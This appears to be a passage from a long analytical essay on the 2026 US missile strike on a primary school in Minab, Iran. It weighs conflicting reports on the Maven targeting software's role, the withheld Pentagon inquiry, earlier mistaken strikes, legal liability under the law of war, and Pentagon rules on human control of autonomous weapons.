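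Counts of the dead vary, but those based on names deserve more trust, and they fall between 156 and 168. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old foetus. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars has also identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, and gives an upper figure of 168, although its record still gives a minimum of 152 in another passage. Iranian officials told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, and CNN quoted state media as reporting the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

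### Four reports about AI

Reporters have given different answers to the question of whether AI was to blame.

| When (2026) | Report | Main failure | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Albergotti, in Semafor | Analysts missed the changes or did not record them | Not to blame, and might have caught the mistake |
| June | Bloomberg, summarised by The Decoder | The analyst's note never reached the target database | Did not create the old entry |
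| July | CNN, including Cohen | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Not discussed |
| September | Bloomberg, summarised by EconoTimes | Old records, and no review by civilian-harm specialists | Recommended the site to staff who trusted it too much |

The sources for the March account, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said the compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for computer vision software to compare images from different dates if anything looked odd. Much of this describes normal practice, and the sources did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison. Officials also told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused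 the error.

By September, Bloomberg had sources involved in the internal review, who were in a better position to know. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, likewise lists old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI as the causes. But these sources were anonymous too, and the report they described is secret. Officers who had ignored warnings might also prefer to say they had trusted a program.

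The four reports are largely compatible. A person could have classified the building correctly when it was still part of the base, an analyst could have entered the correction in the wrong tool, Maven could have turned the old entry into a recommendation, and commanders could have accepted it despite an alert. The reports disagree mainly about whether staff would have checked the entry if they had compiled the list by hand.

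Maven's logs could settle much of this. If planners had put the building on a first-day list before anyone ran the software, Maven's recommendation added little. If Maven moved it to the top from among thousands of dormant entries, the software made a larger difference. The logs might also show whether the alert about old data appeared on the screen where officers saw the recommendation. An officer who clicked past the alert made a different mistake from one who never saw it because the program had dropped it.

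Investigators would also need records from before Maven to compare with the logs. If staff requested new images for 30 per cent of old entries before Maven and 3 per cent with it, that would be good evidence that the software, or the pace it made possible, had weakened the check. If the rate was 3 per cent both times, the habit of not requesting new images predated Maven. Such figures may exist inside Central Command, but nobody has published them.

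Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies current tasks can speed up such errors. He added that armed forces rarely ask for software features that would prevent civilian harm. The Decoder describes one such feature, which would automatically compare target lists with public services like Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The same technology could therefore have made the strike less likely if someone had used it for this check.

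### What each contributor could have known

The provisional list below, based on the reports, shows who was in a position to prevent the strike. Some entries are inferences, and the unpublished findings could change them.

| Contributor | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 | That the building was no longer part of the base | Tell the people who maintained the target database, if aware that the tool had no link to it |
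| DIA staff and managers | That many entries were old and some tools did not feed the database | Correct the entry, or connect the tools |
| Imagery analysts | What the site looked like in newer pictures | Report the change, if someone asked about the site |
| Central Command's target developers | That the data was old, and that a school was online at that location | Search, order new images or ask for vetting |
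| Civilian-harm specialists | That the school existed, if they had examined the site | Advise against the strike |
| The defense secretary | That staff cuts would leave fewer people to check targets | Keep the staff, or give their work to others |
| Commanders who approved the strikes | That warnings applied to the list | Remove or postpone targets until someone had checked them |
| People who supplied and configured Maven | Whether recommendations showed the age of the data | Make the system hold back entries with unresolved alerts |
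| Missile crews | Probably only the coordinates and the timing | Probably nothing |

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders have the weakest excuse, because they had the authority to remove a target and had received a reason to doubt the list. Like Thompson's oil executive, they didn't need to foresee the particular lapse to be responsible for it. If the alerts never reached them, much of the blame moves to whoever received the alerts and let the list go forward.

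The analyst has the strongest excuse, apart from the missile crews. They did the careful work that everyone else skipped, and were at fault only if they knew the note would have no effect. Yet the analyst may be easier to identify than the managers who left the tools unconnected, because the note has an author and a date, and the failure to connect the tools left no such record.

The responsibility of software suppliers is harder to determine. A program that accurately repeats an official entry has not malfunctioned, and Palantir could say that the military was responsible for the data. But an armed force can foresee that some recommendations will be out of date if it buys a system to rank thousands of targets from a database that auditors have criticised. The public doesn't know who accepted the system for use with that database, or what tests came first.

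### An inquiry without published findings

After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three phases. Cohen's sources said that staff completed the first two within a week, and that these indicated the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this review, an omission the sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

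Cohen's sources connected this with an earlier dispute in 2025, when a third-phase assessment by the DIA contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A US official told CNN, however, that the Pentagon meant its independent investigation to replace the third phase, because agencies involved in the strike should not be examining it.

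A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led that investigation and interviewed service members. The findings went to Central Command in April, but the command restricted access to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources complained that other commanders, who were still ordering strikes on Iran, could not learn from the interviews. The US official said the delay allowed further examination, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That plausibly explains why the inquiry was long, but not why officers who could use the lessons were unable to see them.

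In early March, Trump blamed Iran for the strike, then promised to accept the investigation's result. In July he told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the findings "when the appropriate time is right."

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon about the Iran school strike. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, and the House Democrats asked in their letter whether Maven had identified the school as a target. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand on 13 July, in which some two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Republican senator Mike Rounds also told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected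 a full report.

In a letter on 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when the findings would be published. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported two days later that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The findings were still secret more than three weeks after the elections on 3 November.

Other bodies have investigated without the American records. The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Jeyaretnam (2026) covered the mission's report on 18 September in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" and called for a congressional hearing that would include the role of AI. Satellite images and missile fragments can establish whose weapon it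 was and what it hit, but not which officer saw a warning.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Barisha

Three earlier American strikes offer a comparison.

| Strike | What the inquiry blamed | Discipline | What the military published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, October 2015 (42 killed) | Human errors, along with failures of procedure and equipment | Administrative measures against 16 people, and no criminal charges | A redacted report of more than 3,000 pages, after nearly seven months |
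| Kabul, August 2021 (10 killed) | Errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication | None | An admission within three weeks, then a summary of a later review |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 (2 killed, 1 maimed) | Nothing, because the first review rejected the survivor's claim | None announced | No results from a second review |

In Kunduz, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates led their targeting system to an open field, so they searched for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters a minute before firing. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital,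 but did not notice that the coordinates matched, though a simple program could have compared them in less than a second.

In Kabul, a drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous" before reporters showed that the military had attacked the wrong man. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the team had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation that nobody be punished. *The New York Times* later had to sue to obtain parts of Central Command's investigation.

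Both inquiries established much about how the mistake happened, and one led to discipline, though critics wanted a criminal investigation of Kunduz. Both examined decisions that a small group of people made over minutes or hours, whereas investigators in the Minab case have to trace an entry through several agencies over more than a decade.

The Barisha strike happened during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that a man named Barakat was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

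The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Outsiders who examined the strike before then had no reason to ask what the software had detected, how it had described the vehicle or how often it made mistakes. The military may have asked these questions internally. Detecting a vehicle is different from calling it hostile, and the commander still had to decide that these three men were a threat. But without the software, the people watching might never have seen the vehicle, so this is the clearest of the four cases in which AI may have changed who died.

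Shabibi's analysis for Airwars also found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The list of strikes that used Maven is classified, and Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia earlier that year, so the rise can't be attributed to the software.

A still older case most closely resembles Minab. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Three Chinese citizens died. The New York Times reports that the CIA had used outdated maps and that military planners assumed it had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. In 2000, the CIA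 dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

### The fifth premise after Minab

The Minab investigation reached some of the people involved, and an officer from outside the command wrote the findings. But by late November, no public account reported that anyone had lost a command, received a reprimand or faced a charge. People may have been disciplined privately, but the families and Congress could not know about it.

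This is harder to trust because Central Command commissioned the investigation, received the report and controls who may read it, even though its own officers created the coordinates and its commanders were responsible for approving the targets. An outside general can write an independent report, but that independence achieves little while the command under examination decides when the review is over. Congress is independent enough to judge the military and can hold hearings, but it had not obtained the report.

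Nearly nine months had passed by 26 November, but the delay alone doesn't prove that accountability has failed. The Kunduz report took nearly seven months, and this case is more complicated. If the Pentagon publishes a full account and disciplines those at fault, the fifth premise will have become true, but only after most of a year in which it was false and the same command continued to strike Iran.

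AI does not explain most of this. Classification, a reluctance to embarrass the administration and the number of agencies involved could also have delayed an inquiry into a strike planned without AI. The Belgrade case also makes it hard to argue that people working without AI would have spotted the wrong label. They might have struck fewer places on the first day, and compiling the list more slowly would have left more time for checks. But IRGC naval sites were a priority, the entry was already in the database, and commanders in a hurry could have approved it from a spreadsheet.

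The software matters more to what an investigation must now cover. After Kunduz, investigators could reconstruct the decision from interviews, cockpit recordings and radio messages. For Minab, they also need the version of Maven in use that day, the data it used, its ranking of the targets and the screen each officer saw. If Central Command did not keep these, officers may be unable to explain why this building was among the first 1,000.

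The Minab strike seems to complicate even the argument's first premise, that an identifiable person decides. Central Command presumably knows who approved the strike, but the parents and the members of Congress who have asked for the report do not.

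## Who is liable in law

The law sets different tests for governments, individuals and companies, so one strike can make several of them liable, or only the government. If the Pentagon named the officer who approved the strike on the school, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer had committed a crime. The parents, however, could have a good claim against the United States without knowing the name of anyone involved.

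| Who may be liable | What someone has to prove | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces broke the law of war | An international court, if both states accept one, or the governments themselves |
| A person who planned or ordered the attack | A serious breach, committed intentionally or perhaps recklessly | A criminal court or court-martial |
| A commander, for a subordinate's crime | The crime, control over the subordinate, and a failure to act on what the commander knew or should have known | A criminal court or court-martial |
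| An accessory | Someone else's crime, and a contribution made with a guilty state of mind | A criminal court or court-martial |
| A member of the armed forces, for neglect | A duty and a failure to perform it | Superior officers or a court-martial |
| A contractor | Usually, that a defective product or careless work caused the harm | A civil court |

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined two of the most important treaties, Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute (1998). Additional Protocol I contains the detailed rules on attacks. Israel is not a party to it either, but most of its rules bind all three states as customary law, which applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. The Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which could therefore take up the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security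 Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

### The state

Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States joined, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. A claimant must show that American forces carried out the strike and that it broke the law of war, but doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* calls such a breach an "internationally wrongful act", the standard legal term, and distinguishes it from the war crimes that individuals may have committed in the same operation.

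Few people outside the US government now doubt that the missiles were American, so the dispute is over whether the strike broke the law. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, says the strike appears to have violated the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. If the attackers mistook the school for a naval building, the question is whether they did everything feasible to verify the target.

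The government's best defence is that the law doesn't forbid every mistake. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which accidents and poor military judgement do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions. The manual requires people to judge in good faith on the information available to them, and an official record did describe the building as military. But since 2023 the manual has also included a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Boothby adds that attackers must gather as much relevant information as they can beforehand, and that the long build-up to this war gave them every opportunity to do so.

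The defence looks weak because the school had a website and its own gates. More than 100 US-based experts on international law concluded on 2 April that the strike probably violated the law of war. The fact that information was split among different people also helps the government less than it helps individuals. A commander can truthfully say that nobody passed on the analyst's 2019 note, but the United States can hardly claim it did not know what its own analyst had recorded.

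Iran may also have broken the law. Boothby thinks putting a school so close to a military compound was apparently a clear breach of its duty to protect its own civilians from attack. That would not excuse the United States, because one side's breach does not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, but the families have no obvious court to order it. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have consented, and in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from a treaty that Iran had used to bring cases against it. Iran did sue in that court after the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, notes that the Pentagon also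 admits no wrongdoing when it makes its usual payments to victims, and does not intend them to meet the international standard for compensation.

### Those who "plan or decide upon an attack"

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The phrase clearly covers the officer who approves an attack, but it is less clear who else it covers. Switzerland declared that these duties applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005.

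The word "plan" plausibly covers the staff officer who prepared the school's entry for the first day's target list. It does not naturally cover the analyst who recorded the building as military when it was still part of the base, because that record was correct at the time and the analyst was not planning an attack. Commentators quoted by Kumar point out that senior commanders can do things that junior ones cannot, so the duty to obtain information may also reach the highest levels. A four-star general, unlike a lieutenant, can order an update to a region's no-strike list.

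It is harder to say whether people who configure software are planning an attack. An officer who chooses which databases Maven will use for a particular campaign is planning its attacks in the ordinary sense of the word, but an engineer who wrote general ranking code for many users two years earlier probably isn't. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) would include more of these people, arguing that designers who set a system's thresholds and choose its training data effectively take part in targeting because they determine which targets a commander will see.

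Someone the phrase doesn't cover may still have a duty. The first paragraph of Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians without specifying who must take it, and Boothby reads it as covering everyone involved in an attack. The state is responsible for all of them, so a claim against it depends little on which of them failed, but a prosecutor must connect a particular person to a particular duty.

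### Does verifying a target include verifying the AI?

Marta Bo, a researcher on international criminal law, argues that it does. Bo set out the argument in March, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), and it can be put in four steps:

1. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful.
2. When staff rely on a program's recommendations, the quality of their verification depends on the program's data and settings.
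3. Platforms like Maven let planners choose the data, flag old entries and ask for newer images, so checking these things is feasible.
4. Planners who fail to do so have therefore failed to take a feasible precaution.

The argument works without a new law for AI. A planner who never asks how old a program's data is has failed to take care, much like a gunner who never checks whether the sights are aligned. The argument also makes the people who set up the system relevant to the inquiry, even if they never looked at Minab.

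The last step of Bo's argument, that bad configuration would violate the duty "in itself", is weak. The duty is to verify the target, and staff can sometimes do that without the program. If planners had used ten-year-old data and then sent a drone to photograph every building on the list, they would have found the school and met the duty. Poor configuration is a breach when nobody corrects for it. Bo also criticises the apparent lack of any check against other sources, and the two failures together make a much stronger case than either alone.

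The manufacturer's general tests would not be enough either. A program may recognise ships and launchers very accurately and still repeat an outdated label for a school. Planners would have to test it for their own use, with the database it will draw on. When Bo wrote, early reports suggested that Maven was probably not the main cause of the error. Later reports that staff trusted its recommendations too much make the argument more relevant to this case.

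### Intention, recklessness and mistake

Only some violations of the law of war are war crimes. Kumar explains that a failure to take precautions is not one of the "grave breaches", which are automatically war crimes. To treat such a failure as a war crime, a court would have to find that the violation was serious, with grave consequences for the victims, and that someone committed it with a guilty state of mind.

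Experts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. A reckless person doesn't want the harm but knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk of causing it. The ICRC's study of customary law counts recklessness as enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person shelling a town who "takes a high and unjustifiable risk that civilians will be killed".

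The opposing view, that recklessness is not enough, also has good support. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime, where knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. The American military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Kumar points out that this narrower reading would not protect an American from prosecution under international law. A foreign court that claims universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain crimes wherever they happened, could apply the broader reading.

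Boothby holds that the strike would be the war crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. Bo goes further, and thinks it would be hard to deny that the targeteers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The claim about intent is difficult to accept, because a person who believes a building is a barracks doesn't intend to bomb a school. Whether the targeteers consciously accepted the risk depends on what they knew. An officer who saw the alerts about old data and approved the list anyway had a specific reason to expect mistakes, while an officer who never saw the alerts may only have been careless. Bo also makes a more cautious and persuasive point, that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness but does not prove it.

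The risk also grows with the number of targets one person approves. If one in 500 old entries is wrong, as supposed earlier, an officer who approves a single target takes a 0.2 per cent risk of a mistake, which a court might not consider high. An officer who approves 1,000 will very probably make at least one mistake. The same failure to check could therefore be reckless for a commander who approved the whole list but only negligent for someone who approved one target on it.

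### The UN mission's finding

In September, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) quotes this finding from paragraph 126 of the mission's report, A/HRC/63/61. The mission noted that it had received neither replies from the United States nor full disclosure of the American investigation.

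"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the Human Rights Council will discuss the report but that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. The finding is useful evidence of state responsibility, but because it names a country rather than a person, a prosecutor would have to build a new case against each suspect.

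Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission based its conclusion on a reckless failure to verify the target. But it found another American strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd, disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. Rona thinks the mission could have done more to make its case convincing. The critic at Opinio Juris calls the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, despite having no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

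One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate". In Additional Protocol I, the first kind of indiscriminate attack is one not directed at a specific military objective, such as firing rockets into a town without aiming at anything in particular. The missiles in Minab hit the buildings they were aimed at, and the attackers seem to have thought each one was military. On this view, they made a precise attack on the wrong building, which is a failure of precautions and not an indiscriminate attack.

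The mission's defenders could reply that precision doesn't matter, because someone who fires at coordinates without caring whether they mark a barracks or a school has not really directed the attack at a military objective. That argument has force if the attackers knew the list was unreliable, but much less if they honestly thought someone had checked it. The evidence of what they believed is in the records the Pentagon has withheld.

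Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues more generally that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public legal clarity immediately after an attack kills civilians. Specialists were still working through the Minab school strike in November, nine months later. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examined that month whether the strike broke the law of war, and took up American accountability in a second article the next day. It makes sense to treat the two questions separately, because a clear answer on legality can leave accountability unresolved.

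### Commanders

A commander who orders a crime is liable for ordering it. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order, under the doctrine of command responsibility. The Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for such a crime only if forces under the commander's effective control committed it, and the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a somewhat stricter test, under which the commander must have had information that gave notice of the danger.

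The "should have known" standard requires an underlying crime, so the alerts and the public website are not enough on their own to make a commander liable for Minab. An analyst who knew about the children and hid it might have committed a crime that the commander should have discovered. But if the staff were only careless, the commander had no crime to prevent, however poor the supervision was.

This means, oddly, that a general who negligently fails to stop a subordinate from murdering civilians can be guilty of a war crime, while one who negligently approves a strike that kills the same number of civilians usually is not. One can defend the difference because somebody chose to commit murder in the first case, but the victims' families might consider the general's failure just as serious in both.

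Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander must train subordinates, intervene when they are about to break the law and discipline them if they do. For an AI system, training would mean designing, testing and updating it properly, and intervening would mean monitoring it and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible, because punishing software is pointless. Scharf and Bazzy would also count some developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each has authority over part of the system.

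Under the proposal, commanders would no longer benefit from not asking questions, because the negligence standard obliges them to seek out reasonably available information. But the doctrine would still require a crime, and a program's wrong label is not a war crime because a program has no guilty mind. Judges could drop that requirement, but they would then be creating a new offence of negligent killing in war, which is a bigger step than Scharf and Bazzy suggest. The doctrine also fits developers badly, because they usually can't stop a strike or punish anyone for it.

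### Accessories

Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal relies on accessory liability, which covers people who help with someone else's crime. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. He gave fighters weapons and other support that helped them attack the village of Bogoro, and the court convicted him because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group's crimes. Scharf and Bazzy compare AI systems to Katanga because the systems help others kill but don't kill anyone themselves. They would call the system a "digital co-perpetrator" and prosecute the humans who knowingly contributed to its use despite the risks.

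The comparison fails because the Rome Statute requires a group with a common criminal purpose for this kind of liability. The fighters at Bogoro meant to attack civilians, and Katanga knew it. Nobody has produced evidence that Central Command had a criminal purpose when it struck the school. An engineer who knew that Maven repeated old labels would have contributed to a mistake, and no one can be an accessory unless someone else has committed a crime.

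The proposal works better when the people using a system know that it will select civilians. Abraham's sources said the Israeli army accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender. If that is right, whoever approved the use of the list could foresee that thousands of the names would be wrong, and a prosecutor could at least argue that they consciously accepted those people's deaths. Someone who knowingly supplied or maintained the system for that purpose might then be an accessory. Scharf and Bazzy sometimes go further and include people who only *should* have known what they were contributing to. *Katanga* doesn't support that, because the court based Germain Katanga's conviction on what he actually knew.

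They prefer these adaptations to strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. Strict liability would require new treaties, and they think it unsuitable for crimes that carry such moral condemnation. The moral objection is a good reason to reject strict liability when individuals face prison, but not when a government would have to pay.

### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. Under American military law, dereliction of duty covers a service member who knew, or reasonably should have known, of a duty and neglected it. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a staff officer had a duty to check the target and failed to do so, not that the officer was indifferent to children's lives. This fits much of what seems to have gone wrong before Minab.

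More serious charges are harder to use. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American forces, contains no specific war crimes, and Kumar notes that prosecutors use ordinary offences such as murder instead. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, argues that murder and manslaughter are a poor fit for targeting decisions. After the Kunduz strike, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but it did not call this a war crime because it reserves that term for intentional acts.

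Discipline also depends on superiors, who may have contributed to the failure themselves. Civilian employees of the Defense Intelligence Agency are harder to discipline because they generally fall outside the military code, though the agency can dismiss them. Boothby says an inquiry may have to pause if it finds evidence of offences by particular people, to avoid prejudicing a prosecution. That would be a legitimate reason to keep some findings secret, but the Pentagon has not publicly given it.

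### Developers and contractors

An engineer or executive can commit a war crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove the same guilty state of mind as for anyone else. The International Criminal Court can't try a company, because its jurisdiction covers only human beings. Victims suing for compensation is more likely than a prosecution, but American law gives military suppliers strong defences.

The Supreme Court established the government contractor defence in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable for such a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of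 dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Under the first condition, a court would have to find out what the Pentagon approved for Maven. If the Pentagon specified that recommendations should come from the old target database, Palantir could say that it built what the customer ordered. If the Pentagon asked only for "better targeting" and left the design to the company, the defence would be weaker. The third condition could matter most, because a supplier that knew its program hid alerts about old data and didn't say so could not rely on the defence.

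A second defence concerns combat. Congress has allowed people to sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not over the combat activities of its forces in wartime or for claims arising in a foreign country. Judges have extended the combat exception to contractors. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the government and companies involved in the ship's Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. In 2009, another appeals court dismissed suits by Iraqis against contractors at the Abu Ghraib prison because the military had kept command of the operations the contractors took part in.

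A family from Minab that sued a software company would face both defences, and the government could also try to keep the evidence secret on national security grounds. A company that departed from the military's instructions would have a weaker claim to protection. The defences exist to keep courts from second-guessing the government's military choices through suits against its suppliers. That makes sense when the government knowingly made the choice, but it is a poor reason to shield a company from liability for a defect it concealed.

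### Mistakes that nobody is punished for

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the accountability problem with AI, an argument Bo describes and replies to in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Heller points out that a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. The same is true when a conventional weapon malfunctions. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake and nobody is guilty, the law has treated the two cases alike. He argues that the lack of accountability should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

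Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. Calling something a "mistake" can hide failures that an organisation could have predicted and fixed. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly. Armed forces publish little about how often people misidentify targets, and a program's accuracy in tests may not hold in a new war. The errors also combine, because people choose the data, a program ranks the targets, and other people trust the ranking.

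Heller's description of the criminal law is hard to dispute, and it fits Minab in one respect. Proving a war crime would be just as difficult if the staff had copied the old entry from a spreadsheet. But Heller's example is a single soldier who made an honest mistake, perhaps in seconds, while in Minab the military had years to correct the entry and chose the day of the attack. Bo is right that the law should require more of an organisation in that position, but that doesn't mean a court should convict the last person who relied on the entry.

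The law may leave no individual criminally liable in several kinds of case:

- Everyone took proper care, but the enemy had disguised a school as a barracks.
- Several people were careless, and none of them knowingly took a serious risk.
- One person knew that the building was a school but had no part in the strike, and those who ordered the strike did not know.
- Someone did act criminally, but the United States does not prosecute and no other court can reach the suspect.

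The first case is not a defect, since punishing people who took every reasonable precaution would be unjust. The second and third are acceptable only if other kinds of responsibility work. Criminal conviction is a severe penalty, and a lower standard of guilt might mainly catch junior officers, just as the housing office's caseworker might be blamed for the effects of an impossible workload set by a manager. Discipline for neglect and reparation from the state suit these cases better. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of war requires people to learn from the Minab strike and make reforms that prevent the next failure. The fourth case is plainly a defect, but one of enforcement, so a broader definition of war crimes would not help if no court could apply it.

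The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a different remedy. In a 2016 article, Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argued that states should have to pay for such harm under a law of "war torts", or civil wrongs committed in war. *War Torts* (2022) extended the proposal to civilian harm from all kinds of weapons, including harm from lawful attacks. A family would have to prove that the state's forces caused the harm, but not that anyone committed a crime.

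This would cover even the disguised school, where the families get nothing under criminal law or the ordinary law of state responsibility. It might also encourage checking, because comparing old and new images of every site on a first-day target list would cost far less than compensation for even one school. The incentive would be weaker if the money came from the national treasury rather than the budget of the command that skipped the check. A rich country might also treat the payments as a routine cost of bombing, and families might receive money without an explanation. The largest obstacle is that states would have to agree to the system, and the United States has so far preferred to make payments without admitting liability.

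## What rules on human control require

Courts review a strike after it has gone wrong. Governments also have rules meant to keep humans in control before a strike, but few of these rules do much to make the five premises true. Most military rules concern autonomous weapons, so they may not apply to a program like Maven, which recommends targets to people. European civilian law deals more directly with software that only makes recommendations.

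### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also do so with "appropriate care", according to a summary by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

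The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgement suits every situation. That is fair, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond while planners may have weeks to study a warehouse. But unless someone writes down what a particular operation needs, an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target can claim that 20 seconds was appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American wording with that of allies and ends with five draft procedures for units, because official doctrine doesn't yet include any.

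The directive's scope is a bigger problem. It covers a missile that chooses a ship by itself, but it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". That exclusion seems to apply to a program that ranks buildings for a human to approve, even if it proposes a thousand buildings to a hurried officer. One could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system when a user orders a strike through it, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes wide disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means. But members of Congress also seem to think the directive excludes such programs. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

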